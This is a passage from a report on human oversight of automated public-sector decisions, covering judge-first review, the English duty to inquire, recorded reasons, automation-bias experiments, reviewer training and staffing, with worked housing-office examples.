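Lee and colleagues tested whether an arbitrary difference in a score changes an expert's decision. They worked with a selective American university in the 2021–22 admissions cycle, when many applicants were no longer submitting test scores. Admissions officers saw each application with a score from 1 to 10 based on the applicant's predicted chance of admission.

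The researchers built two models from the same kinds of data, using the same method but slightly different historical records. The models were about equally accurate overall, so the researchers did not have to deliberately show officers a score known to be worse, which would have been unfair to applicants. The two models still gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants. For each of 19,545 applications, the officer saw the score from one of the models, chosen at random. The researchers could then compare applicants who got the more favourable of their two scores with those who got the less favourable one.

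On average, a more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission, even where the models disagreed substantially. This is encouraging, because admission did not depend much on an arbitrary choice between models. But officers who are not swayed by arbitrary differences in scores may not be swayed by informative ones either, and then the score does little good. Because every application came with a score, the experiment cannot show whether having one changed how officers worked. It also did not test whether their decisions were right, and Lee and colleagues argue that admissions have no single correct answer to test against.

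The result should not reassure the Home Office much. The officers had the essays and recommendation letters, and the score was one coarse number that triggered no automatic action. The score did not summarise or replace the essays, whereas a caseworker who is short of time can read an asylum summary instead of the transcript.

### Judging before seeing the recommendation

An office can also change the order in which reviewers see information. Under a judge-first design, the reviewer studies the evidence and commits to a provisional decision before seeing the system's recommendation, then compares the two and decides. *DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes a tool that uses this order for evaluating documents such as grant proposals. After reviewers complete their own assessment, the tool shows it beside the system's, with excerpts from the document to support each of the system's points.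 The researchers demonstrated the tool on a simulated review of one academic paper but did not test whether the order improved reviewers' judgment.

There are still good reasons to expect some benefit. The recommendation cannot influence a judgment that the reviewer has already made, and a disagreement gives her a specific reason to look again. The provisional decision also improves the record. If a reviewer writes "approve", sees "refuse" and then refuses, a later reader can see that she changed her mind after seeing the recommendation. If she had seen the recommendation first, the record would show only that she agreed with it.

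The main drawback of having reviewers judge each case before seeing the tool's recommendation is the extra time. If a full assessment takes 20 minutes and checking a recommendation takes five, the housing office would need about 667 hours instead of 167 to review all 2,000 recommended refusals this way. Reviewers may also become attached to their first answer and reject a correct recommendation, or enter a careless first answer because they know they will see the tool's answer next.

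The housing office's reviewers receive only cases recommended for refusal, so they know the recommendation as soon as a file arrives, even if the screen hides it. To keep it secret, the office would have to mix in some cases recommended for approval, which would add work but also give those applicants a human review. The office might ask reviewers to judge a file before seeing the recommendation only in difficult cases or in a random share of files.

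For asylum summaries, judging first would mean that the caseworker reads the transcript before the summary. The summary would then save her much less time on a first reading, but it could still help her recall a case she had read weeks earlier, and she would more easily notice what it left out.

### The duty to inquire

English public law also limits how far an official can rely on information without investigating it. The leading case is *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside* (1977). A newly elected council had dropped an approved plan to replace its grammar schools, and the education secretary ordered it to go ahead. He doubted that the council could select pupils for the grammar schools in time, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate. Lord Diplock's test was whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information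 needed to answer it. The minister had not, because he never established whether the council could manage without the teachers.

In 2023, Kazim and Tomlinson suggested that an official who relies too much on an automated prompt may breach this duty by failing to learn enough about the facts of the case. In March 2026, the legal opinion for Open Rights Group extended the argument from automation bias to the tools themselves. It concluded that the Home Office had a "heightened" duty to measure the asylum tools' errors, effect on decisions and risk of bias, to consider alternatives, and to keep monitoring the tools after launch.

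In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, published on 2 December, Huq (2026) argues that when AI materially influences an official's decision, reasonable inquiry should cover the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. How much inquiry is needed depends on the legal context and on how heavily the official relies on the system.

Courts normally intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient, so failing to make a sensible further inquiry is not in itself unlawful. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is demanding enough for AI. Huq thinks it is adequate, because information about a tool becomes central to a rational decision when an authority relies heavily on the tool. Keeping the standard would avoid the need for a new legal test, but it would leave authorities considerable room to argue that a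 modest pilot was enough.

Lord Sales, a Supreme Court justice, reached a similar point from the rule that officials must consider what is relevant. In his lecture *AI and Public Law*, Sales (2025) proposed that courts examine, among other things, whether the human decision-maker considered the system's accuracy in live use. An individual caseworker cannot measure that accuracy, so the department needs to measure it and tell her the result. Neither Sales's proposal nor Huq's argument is a court ruling, and the duty to inquire applies to public authorities, not private employers.

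### What the case record must preserve

An auditor or judge who later examines a decision needs to know what the reviewer had in front of her at the time. The office should save the tool's output and the versions of the documents that were on file. A link to the current file is not enough, because applicants send new documents, staff correct data and suppliers update tools. Running the tool again may not help either. Zhang and colleagues log every run of their system because the same prompt can produce different outputs.

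For application 5206 at the invented housing office, which here uses a judge-first design, the stored view might contain:

- **Evidence:** the income statement of 3 March, the landlord's letter of 9 March and a bank statement, as they stood on the day of the decision.
- **Tool output:** the full summary, the recommendation "refuse", the explanation "income above the limit" and the confidence score of 71%.
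- **Facts about the tool:** version 3.2, its settings and any prompt, the warning about recent job losses, and the error rate displayed to the reviewer.
- **Order:** income statement opened at 10:05; provisional decision "approve" at 10:14; recommendation shown at 10:15; landlord's letter opened at 10:16; final decision at 10:20.
- **Not opened:** the bank statement.

The last entry would matter if the applicant later appealed on the basis of the bank statement, because it shows that the statement was on file and the reviewer decided without opening it. The legal opinion similarly calls for an audit trail of each step in an asylum decision, to check that caseworkers have not disregarded the source material. If the Home Office also kept the exact summary the tool produced, an auditor could compare it with the transcript and see whether information missing from the decision was already missing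 from the summary.

The reviewer still needs to give her own reasons, because she may open a document without reading it, and the stored view cannot show what she made of it. The copies will also contain sensitive details about people's finances, health or persecution. An office can reduce the duplication by storing version numbers instead of copies, provided that its filing system keeps each old version unchanged for as long as someone could challenge the decision.

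## Recorded reasons: what to write, and for which decisions

A recorded reason is the reviewer's own ground for a decision, written in the case record when she decides. It is easily confused with the tool's explanation, which gives the basis for the recommendation, and with the notice, which tells the applicant what the office decided and why. In a simple refusal all three might mention income, but they can differ. Suppose a housing tool recommends refusing someone because last year's income was too high. The reviewer sees that this year's income is low enough, but refuses because the applicant already has a secure tenancy. If the software then fills in the notice from the recommendation, the applicant will appeal with payslips, which are irrelevant to the real ground.

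Recorded reasons have three uses, each with its own requirement. Having to write a reason may make the reviewer think, but only if she writes it before she settles on a decision. A colleague or auditor can check the decision against the reason if it names the facts and documents she relied on. Applicants can use it to contest the decision if the office passes it on in words they understand.

### Reasons only for overrides

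Poland's job centres required counsellors to type a justification only if they changed a profile. The Home Office has a similar requirement for Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), a tool that applies fixed rules to immigration records and recommends people for enforcement steps, such as preparing their removal from the UK. Privacy International (2025), a campaign group that obtained training materials through freedom of information requests, describes how it works in a complaint to the ICO.

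Caseworkers do not have to explain why they accept a recommendation, but if they reject one, they must pick a reason from a menu and update other Home Office systems so that the tool does not recommend the same person again. They can also add a comment. For several types of case, caseworkers have 20 days to change a rejection but only five to change an acceptance, so they have less time to correct the mistake that could lead to wrongful enforcement.

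According to the training materials, the Home Office collects these reasons to find faults in the rules or the data. This is sensible, but it can only reveal faults that caseworkers noticed.

The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) on an earlier information request includes the Home Office's reply to concerns about the tool. The department says it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations and encourages staff to reject inappropriate ones. It also says that a person reviews every recommendation where the decision would affect a migrant, and that accepting one starts no action until staff enter it in the main casework system. The ICO accepted this account, but the dispute was about what the department had to disclose, so the notice does not settle whether the reviews are adequate under data protection law.

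The lack of targets matters because targets caused much of the harm in Robodebt. But a caseworker with a long queue will still finish sooner by accepting the tool's output, whatever her managers encourage. IPIC was still among the tools Chiusi (2026) listed in *Automated Discrimination* in October, and he called it opaque.

### Why accepting becomes the default

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, offer a model of what happens when departing from a recommendation is costly. In housing terms, an officer can make two mistakes. Refusing someone who qualifies has a cost R, and approving someone who does not has a cost A. Given everything she knows, including the recommendation, she thinks there is a probability p that the applicant does not qualify. She minimises the expected cost by approving when

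p ≤ R / (R + A).

Now suppose that the tool recommends refusal, and that she will suffer an extra personal cost D if she approves and proves to be wrong. This could be an audit or a manager's anger. She will then approve only when

p ≤ R / (R + A + D).

If R and A are both 1 and D is 2, the threshold falls from 50% to 25%. She would give a home to an applicant she thinks is 70% likely to qualify if there were no extra penalty, but with it she refuses, even though her information about the applicant is the same. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that the tool should less often make the recommendation that carries a penalty when overridden, and should make no recommendation when it is unsure.

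Their extra burden arises only when an override proves wrong, whereas an officer must fill in an override form even when she is right, but the effect is similar. If filling in the form is a fifth as burdensome to her as making a mistake, the threshold in the example falls from 50% to 40%. If she has to write an equally demanding reason whichever way she decides, the effort cancels out and the threshold returns to 50%. In practice, an acceptance usually takes less effort to justify, because she can copy the tool's explanation.

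Experimental evidence suggests that even a little extra work makes people less likely to correct an AI system's errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions while labelling data. *Bias in the Loop* reports that participants who had to type the right value after flagging an error made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions. Participants' attitude to AI mattered more than their demographic background, and sceptics caught more errors.

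A recommendation can also change decisions when no form is involved. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail in Kentucky, where judges already had a prediction of each defendant's risk. From June 2011 the state also recommended that judges not set money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. The risk calculation stayed the same, so better prediction cannot explain any effect the recommendation had.

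Lenient decisions rose by about 50% for these defendants. Part of the increase might have come from the new policy also requiring judges to consider the predictions, which some had previously ignored. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendations alone raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, those near the boundary between moderate and high risk. Judges were probably more lenient because they could share blame with the state when they followed its advice. Albright infers this motive from the pattern of decisions, but it fits the model well. It also means that equalising the paperwork would remove only one of the deterrents to an override.

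### Reasons for both choices

In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) tested what happens when people must explain acceptances as well as rejections. Students on a data science course at an American university had 20 minutes to write a short research proposal. A language model, GPT-4.1, then gave each student eight suggestions for improving the proposal, four designed to be sound and four to be flawed. The flawed suggestions were a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references, an irrelevant data source, an illogical reading of possible results, and an unsuitable structure.

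In the main comparison, 65 students accepted or rejected each suggestion, and another 64 did the same but had to write a brief reason each time. Students who wrote reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% in the other group. They also accepted slightly more of the sound ones (86% against 81%), though that difference could easily be chance. So they had become better at telling sound suggestions from flawed ones, not just more suspicious.

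A third group of 62 could accept all the suggestions with one choice, as in many commercial tools, and 32% did so. Among students who had to decide on each suggestion separately, 31% of those who gave no reasons accepted all eight, compared with 16% of those who gave reasons. An office that adds a confirmation click for every case can therefore expect little benefit from the click.

The reasons were often poor. The most common reason for accepting a flawed suggestion was vague approval, such as "worth adding" or "it's reasonable". Some students rejected every flawed suggestion with the same words, "Not really necessary". Others rejected a flawed suggestion for reasons unrelated to its flaw. Of the students who rejected the false theory, only 14 mentioned that it might be untrue, while 18 objected solely that it contradicted their argument or was irrelevant to it. Both groups would look equally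 careful in a log of accepted and rejected suggestions, but the written reasons show that the 18 might well have accepted a false theory that supported their argument.

This is weak evidence about officials. The students were improving their own work and wrote eight reasons in one session, whereas a housing officer decides about strangers and might write hundreds of reasons a year, so the effect could wear off. Half of the suggestions were flawed, compared with 15% of the housing tool's recommended refusals, so the students had far more errors to find. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of spending longer on the task. However, the exercise was ungraded, and officials might take more care if they knew someone would read their reasons. An office can reasonably expect some benefit, but not a fall of 24 percentage points.

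### Answering for the process or the result

Psychologists distinguish process accountability, where people must justify how they reached a decision, from outcome accountability, where they answer for how it turned out. A duty to record reasons is a form of process accountability. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* reports that most judgement researchers prefer process accountability, because people who answer for results can become anxious, think less carefully and persist with failing choices. Outcome accountability could also make people more afraid of wrongly overriding the algorithm, a fear that McLaughlin and Spiess describe.

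But the benefit depends on the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which process accountability led to better judgements than outcome accountability in fairly simple tasks, where people could weigh each piece of information separately. It had no such advantage in more complex tasks, where the meaning of one fact depended on the others. Comparing an income with a limit is a simple task, but deciding whether an illness, a debt and a threatened eviction together amount to hardship is a complex one. A duty to explain might therefore help least in the cases where an officer's judgement matters most. The office would still want reasons in those cases, since others need them to check the decision.

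Telling people that they are accountable seems to do little. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues report an early flight simulation study in which imposing accountability on pilots did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who felt accountable performed better, but that finding came from a later look at the data, and conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and fly better. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a hiring experiment in which reminding people that the final decision was theirs also did not help. An on-screen message saying "You are responsible for this decision" is therefore a poor substitute for asking people what they based the decision on.

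### What doctors write when they override alerts

Hospitals show what can happen to override reasons when staff must give them all day. Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, excessive doses and drug interactions, and often asks for a reason if they override a warning. In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022) studied two hospitals in Saudi Arabia, where doctors overrode 4.2 million of 4.4 million alerts in two and a half years.

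The software offered a menu of reasons and then a box for free text. For 43% of the overrides, the entry was "physician approved override", which only restates that a physician had overridden the alert. For another 38%, it was "no overridden reason selected". Doctors typed something in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and 68% of those entries were nonsense such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

Pharmacists nevertheless judged 79% of the 307 overrides they examined to be appropriate. A useless reason is therefore not good evidence of a bad decision. But the hospitals could not tell from reasons like these which overrides were in the other 21%, so the pharmacists had to check the patients' records.

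Housing officers would face different conditions. The doctors received several alerts per hospital prescription on average, many about duplicate drugs, and routinely overrode them. An officer who gets one recommendation per file has more time and fewer interruptions. Still, a mandatory field is not enough to get people to write actual reasons, especially if nobody reads them.

### Menus and free text

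A menu of reasons is quick to use, and its results are easy to count. If officers choose "tool used out-of-date income" for 90 of 200 overrides, the service manager knows what to fix first. But a menu can record only the reasons its designer thought of, and busy staff may choose whichever option comes first or sounds safest.

Free text can record reasons that a menu leaves out. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a study of a blood pressure alert for patients with kidney disease, doctors chose from options such as "will review chart". They also left 98 comments. Some disagreed with the alert's advice, some explained that the patient could not tolerate the drug, and some thought another doctor should decide. A hospital that wanted to improve the alert would learn more from these comments than from the menu choices.

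People often leave an optional box empty. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of 496 overridden warnings about drug interactions, doctors chose "other" 98 times but explained themselves in only 18 cases. IPIC has the same weakness, because a caseworker can choose "reason not listed" and leave the comment box blank.

The housing office could have officers choose a ground from a short menu, then complete one compulsory sentence naming the decisive fact and the document that shows it. The menu should cover acceptances as well as overrides, and choosing "other" should require an explanation.

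### Stock phrases, late reasons and AI drafts

Careful officers may repeat the same wording. If 600 applicants earn too much, an honest officer will write "income above the limit" 600 times. Repeated wording becomes a problem when nobody can check whether it is true. In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, the most common reason for overriding an allergy alert was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", with no record in that phrase of what the precautions were. "Will repeat the blood pressure measurement", a menu option for the kidney alert, is also a stock phrase, but anyone can look for the second reading. An office can keep its stock phrases if officers add the particulars, such as the amount and the date of the payslip.

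Reasons that a reviewer writes after the decision are harder to judge. Suppose an applicant complains in June about a refusal in March, and the reviewer then writes a careful explanation. It may show that the refusal was defensible, but it is poor evidence of why she refused. She has probably forgotten the file, knows what the complaint is about, and has an interest in looking thorough. The office should accept late explanations as dated additions and never let them replace the original entry.

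Writing reasons at the time does not remove the problem completely, since people can decide in seconds and then look for a justification. The judge-first design helps if the officer has to give a ground for her provisional decision, because she cannot borrow it from a recommendation she has not seen.

An AI draft creates a different problem, because the recorded reason may never have been the reviewer's. The Home Office's Electronic Monitoring Review Tool recommended whether people on immigration bail should keep wearing GPS tags, and also filled in part of the form recording the review's outcome. The department says it stopped using the tool in August 2023, although Privacy International cites a letter from May 2024 that refers to an automated recommendation. When software supplies both a recommendation and the grounds for it, a signature on the form doesn't show that the reviewer considered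 either.

Reading a draft carefully before signing might not be enough either. Tao and colleagues cite research in which people who wrote with an opinionated language model shifted their stated views towards the model's. An officer who starts from a fluent argument for refusal may come to sincerely agree with it.

A workable rule is that the officer first types or dictates the ground for the decision, and software may then correct or translate the wording. The office should not use a model to expand a bare outcome such as "refuse" into a paragraph of reasons. It keeps both versions so that an auditor can see whether the software added a fact or an argument. Banning all AI help would be excessive and hard on officers who are dyslexic or writing in a second language.

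### A bad entry and a good one

Take application 4117 at the invented housing office, which the tool recommends refusing. A bad entry would be:

> Does not meet the criteria. Agree with recommendation.

The officer could paste this into every refusal she accepts. A good entry would be:

> Refuse. Household income is £2,310 a month (statement of 3 March). The limit for a household of three is £2,150. The tool often misses recent job losses, so I checked the latest payslip, which shows the same job and pay. The landlord's letter gives the family until 30 April to leave. This would raise their priority if they qualified, but it does not change the limit. I found nothing on file about illness or disability that would trigger the hardship exception.

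The good entry is useful even if the decision is wrong. An auditor who sees from the tenancy agreement that a grandmother also lives there will know that the officer applied the three-person limit to a household of four. If the applicant received the same points in a letter, he or she could send a newer payslip or a doctor's note. The officer also dealt with the threatened eviction, the fact that most favours the family, which she could easily have left out if she were only looking for support for the recommendation.

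The letter should give the same reason as the entry, though it need not use the same wording, and the office may have to remove information about other people. An officer who cannot explain her recorded reason in a letter the applicant would understand may not understand it herself.

### How much to write

Good entries take time. In Tao and colleagues' experiment, students who did not simply accept all eight suggestions took a median of 297 seconds over them when they had to give reasons, and 121 seconds when they did not. That is about 22 seconds more per suggestion, for reasons that were often a few words long. An entry like the one for application 4117 might take five minutes, and a single sentence citing a fact and a document might take one minute. Based on those guesses, the housing office's options for its 2,000 recommended refusals would be as follows.

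| Rule | Hours a year |
|---|---|
| Full reasons for the 200 overrides, none for acceptances | 17 |
| Short reasons for all 2,000 cases | 33 |
| Short reasons for 1,500 cases, full reasons for 500 | 67 |
| Full reasons for all 2,000 cases | 167 |

The rule that takes the least time leaves most refusals unexplained and makes accepting the algorithm's recommendation the easiest way to clear cases. Writing full reasons for every case would take 150 more hours, which officers might otherwise spend reading files, and officers who write long entries all day are likely to start pasting them. Requiring short reasons for all cases and full reasons for some seems the best compromise.

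The office should require full reasons based on something in the file that the officer cannot change by accepting the recommendation. Requiring them for overrides would recreate the problem with IPIC in a milder form. The office could ask for full reasons in the 250 cases where the tool is least confident or the file mentions illness, disability or a recent job loss, and in another 250 that it picks at random from the rest.

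The office could also use the random group to test how the rule affects its own staff. If officers override more often in that group than in the 1,500 similar cases with short reasons, writing at length is probably changing their decisions, though not necessarily for the better. One year of data would reliably show only a large difference, such as an override rate of 16% instead of 10%. If several years show no difference, the office can save officers time by requiring full reasons only in the cases where an auditor or applicant is most likely to need them.

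## Training, time and specialist support

A duty to write reasons will not help an officer who doesn't know what to look for or has four minutes to read a file. Reviewers need three kinds of competence, and someone can easily have one without the others. They need to know their subject, such as the housing rules and what a payslip can prove. They need to know what the tool does and where it tends to fail. They also need to be able to judge from the file when to distrust a recommendation.

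An officer who joins the fictional housing office from another city may know housing law well but not know that this tool misses recent job losses. The supplier's trainer knows about this gap but doesn't know which benefits count as income. An officer who knows both may still fail to notice that the latest payslip contradicts the recommendation.

Subject knowledge only partly protects people from being misled by wrong algorithmic advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures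 were 79.7% and 19.8%. The researchers had made up the suggestions, so the figures do not show how doctors would perform with a real product. A study of X-ray reading, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, found a smaller effect in the same direction. Wrong AI feedback cut students' accuracy by 9.6% and qualified radiographers' by 4.3%.

### What the training should contain

The EDPS's 2025 paper for the European Union lists a minimum set of training topics. The table groups them by competence, with invented examples from the housing office.

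| Competence | Topics on the list | Housing office example |
|---|---|---|
| Subject knowledge | Criteria for a good decision where there is no clear right answer | What counts as hardship, with past cases |
| Tool knowledge | How the system works, its capabilities and limits; the steps and controls reviewers use | Which documents version 3.2 reads; how to reject a recommendation |
| Judging when to distrust | Examples of wrong recommendations and how to respond; which kind of error does more harm | Ten old files in which the tool missed a job loss |

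The list includes little training in subject knowledge because the paper treats expertise mainly as something an operator should already have. An office that recruits beginners needs to add that training itself. According to the list, organisations should also adapt the training to people's experience.

The EDPS checklist makes training on the tool's limits mandatory for new users, and adds exercises based on known failures. It also warns that an update can make earlier training obsolete. Suppose version 3.3 of the housing tool handles job losses correctly but misreads self-employed income. Reviewers who trained on version 3.2 would keep checking how the tool handles job losses instead of self-employed income, so the oversight plan should state which version each reviewer trained on.

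### Does practice with failures help?

The EDPS bases its advice to show reviewers real failures on a 2008 experiment. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automatic aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail, but it failed during training for only half of them, missing two of ten faults.

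The first time the aid missed a fault in the test, 80% of the students who had only been warned missed it too, compared with 18.2% of those who had practised with missed alarms. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of all students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups, so the practice had not prepared students for wrong advice.

In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey then tested the effect of practice with wrong advice, using 88 students and a similar simulator. They told everyone to check every diagnosis. Of the students who had met a wrong diagnosis early in the session, 4.5% (two people) followed another one at the end, compared with 20.4% (nine people) of those who had not. These numbers are small, and the test came within hours of the first failure. Five of the 11 people who followed the wrong diagnosis at the end had opened all the information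 that showed it was wrong, which is a reason not to treat a log of opened documents as proof of careful reading.

Together, the two experiments suggest that the housing office should train its reviewers on each type of failure separately, including summaries that leave out a letter. It should probably do this at the start, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people's early experience with a system strongly shapes how they use it later.

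Recent studies are less encouraging about general courses. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. After adjustment, doctors offered ChatGPT-4o advice with errors in three of six cases scored 14 percentage points lower than those offered advice without the errors. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped, but the errors clearly still affected the doctors' scores.

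Teaching people where a model fails has also had mixed results. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) found in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* that it helped users predict when a language model was likely to be wrong, but did not find that it made the user and model more accurate together. A housing officer might likewise learn that the model handles job losses poorly and still not work out the right income.

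Simply telling people to be suspicious can backfire. In *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025), participants classified shapes or pictures using advice that became less accurate partway through. Those told to stay sceptical and check all the advice did worse than those given neutral instructions. But *Check the box!* describes a flight simulation in which people who learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify the system did better. One possible reason is that the pilots had something to check the system against, as a housing officer does when a warning names the payslip to open.

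Help at the moment of decision may add to the benefits of training. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained doctors advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light accuracy rating that the researchers derived from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others. The trial does not show which cue helped, and a green light on a wrong recommendation could lead to worse decisions.

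An attendance certificate is weak evidence of any of this. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that a two-hour workshop changed how school pupils used a language model in the short term, and recommends measuring behaviour as well as asking people what they learned. The housing office could end its course by having staff work through unfamiliar files, some with wrong recommendations, and repeat the exercise six months later.

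### How many reviewers the office needs

Suppose the housing office decides to have people review all 10,000 applications, and that a proper review takes 20 minutes. It then needs

10,000 × 20 ÷ 60 ≈ 3,333 hours a year.

A full-time reviewer might spend five hours a day on files for 220 days a year, or 1,100 hours, and the rest of the time on meetings, training and phone calls. The office needs 3,333 hours of review a year, which takes 3,333 ÷ 1,100 ≈ 3.03 reviewers, so three would fall 100 files short.

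If an organisation receives 10,000 applications and a proper review takes 20 minutes, two reviewers with 2,200 hours between them can properly review at most 6,600. The other 3,400 applicants must wait or get an automated decision, or the reviewers must cut the average review to about 13 minutes. If an oversight plan promises a full review of every application with only two reviewers, an auditor can calculate before reviews begin that the plan cannot be met.

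The annual figure also does not show busy periods. Three reviewers can handle 825 files in an average month. If 1,500 applications arrive in September, the office needs 500 review hours but has only 275. It should plan for temporary staff or a later deadline, because otherwise the reviewers will probably spend less time on each file.

The 20-minute figure should come from timing careful reviews of a random sample of files, including difficult ones. The average in the system log would be a poor substitute because it includes any reviews that officers rushed.

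It is uncertain whether time pressure itself increases automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI, describes earlier findings as conflicting and suggests that the effect depends on the task. The evidence for protecting reviewers from competing work is stronger. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, found that people monitor automation less well when other tasks compete for their attention. The EDPS checklist recommends setting a maximum workload per shift and giving reviewers no other tasks during oversight. For the housing office, five hours a day means a maximum of 15 files.

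### Sending only some cases to reviewers

An office with too few reviewers can route cases by confidence, so that people review only those with a confidence score below a chosen threshold. In the earlier example, 290 of the 300 wrong refusals were among the 1,000 refusals that the tool scored at 71%. Reviewing only those 1,000 would cut the work from 667 hours to 333 and still give reviewers the chance to correct the 290 errors. The other 1,000 refusals, which scored 99%, would be solely automated decisions.

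This works only if the scores are informative, and they can depend heavily on the tool's set-up. In *Beyond accuracy*, a November study of AI assurance in public services, Yorke (2026) used GPT-4o to sort 1,200 questions to the UK prime minister into 21 topics. Eight versions of the set-up agreed with human coders 68.2% to 70.3% of the time. Yorke then applied a hypothetical rule that would send every answer with a score below 0.99 to a reviewer.

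Under the standard set-up, the rule flagged 36.0% of answers. The unflagged answers were 83.6% accurate, compared with 69.6% overall, so the rule found many of the errors. When the model had to reason step by step first, the same rule flagged only 0.9%, and accuracy among the rest hardly changed. Across all eight versions, the share flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. For 10,000 housing applications, that range would mean reviewing between 90 and 4,100 files, which would take between 30 and 1,367 hours.

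Part of the gap may come from how Yorke extracted the scores. When the model reasoned first, the score could come from a point before its final answer. The study also tested only one older model on one task, and no one reviewed the flagged answers. It still gives an office good reason to test its threshold on its own files, and again after every change to the tool, but it does not show that reasoning makes models overconfident in general.

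Reviewing only the cases where several versions of a tool disagree can miss cases where a person would disagree with all of them. In Yorke's experiment, there were 191 questions on which all eight versions gave the same answer and the human coders gave a different one.

Even good routing leaves reviewers with the hardest cases, where the recommendation may help least. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Showing people the model's two most likely answers improved their accuracy when the model was right, but did not help significantly on the 76 questions the model got wrong. Low-confidence files are therefore good candidates for the judge-first design.

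The housing office should also review a random 100 of the 1,000 high-confidence refusals, which would take 33 hours. If the scores are accurate, reviewers should find about one error. Finding ten would show that the threshold is letting through far more mistakes than the office thought.

### When to ask a specialist

Some files raise questions that staff can't answer just by spending more time on them. A specialist can help if the office knows what to ask, so the plan should define each specialist's role by the question they will answer. The deadlines below are invented.

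| Specialist | Question | When to refer | Reply within | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject expert | What do the housing rules and the evidence mean here? | Documents conflict, or the reviewer has not met this type of case | Two working days | Documents seen; answer and reasons |
| Technical expert | Did the tool process this file correctly? | The recommendation contradicts a document, with no obvious explanation | One working day | Tool version; fault found; other files affected |
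| Lawyer | What does the law permit or require? | A rule may conflict with the law, or the decision may discriminate | Five working days | Facts assumed; advice given |
| Disability adviser | How does the person's condition affect their needs or their application? | The file mentions a disability, or one might explain a missed deadline | Two working days | Adjustment advised; whether the office made it |
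| Language adviser | What did the person actually say? | A decisive fact depends on a translation | One working day | Original words; corrected translation |

Suppose the tool recommends refusing a woman's application because she left her last home by choice. In her letter, which software translated from Arabic, she writes, "I left because of my brother." A language adviser can say whether her words mean that he asked her to go or threatened her, and a lawyer can say whether leaving under threat counts as a choice. If the reviewer sends the lawyer the whole file and asks only whether the refusal is sound, the lawyer may apply the law correctly to a mistranslation.

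The deadlines should depend on what happens to the applicant in the meantime. Five days is too long for a family that must leave on Friday, so the plan needs an urgent route, a deputy for each specialist and a rule for late replies. The safest rule is that the office refuses no one while a decisive question is open. If a technical expert finds a fault that affects other files, the reviewer may also need to halt the tool.

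In every case, the record should include the reviewer's question to the specialist, the times of the request and the reply, whether the specialist saw the algorithm's recommendation, and what the reviewer did with the answer. The reviewer still makes the decision and should not need the specialist's consent to override the recommendation.

### Second reviewers

Under the EDPS checklist, more than one person should independently review a case when the decision has legal effects or a high impact on people's rights. Two reviewers are independent if one is equally likely to make a mistake whether or not the other makes it. If both have seen the recommendation, they are not independent, because it can mislead them both.

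Suppose two housing reviewers each miss 20% of 300 wrong refusals, or 60. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same refusal in only about 12 cases (20% of 60). But if they miss refusals for the same reason, such as a letter left out of the tool's summary, both will miss the same 60 and the second review will catch none of them. Most offices would probably fall somewhere in between.

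Adding a second person may not reduce automation bias. *Check the box!* reports that flight crews in a simulation were as prone to it as people working alone. But using the same tool does not always make people's mistakes more alike. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and Trainer?*, had medical novices diagnose lung cancer from scans, then calculated how groups of three would have done by majority vote. Without AI, individuals were right 67.8% of the time and groups 70.5%, below the 75.6% expected if their mistakes had been independent. Among novices who used AI only while diagnosing, individuals were right 75.5% of the time and groups 82.6%, closer to the expected 84.9%.

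The novices without AI evidently tended to misread the same scans, and the tool may have helped those who used it by giving them something to compare with their own reading. So hiding the recommendation removes one source of shared mistakes, but people can still make the same mistakes because they had similar training or the file is difficult.

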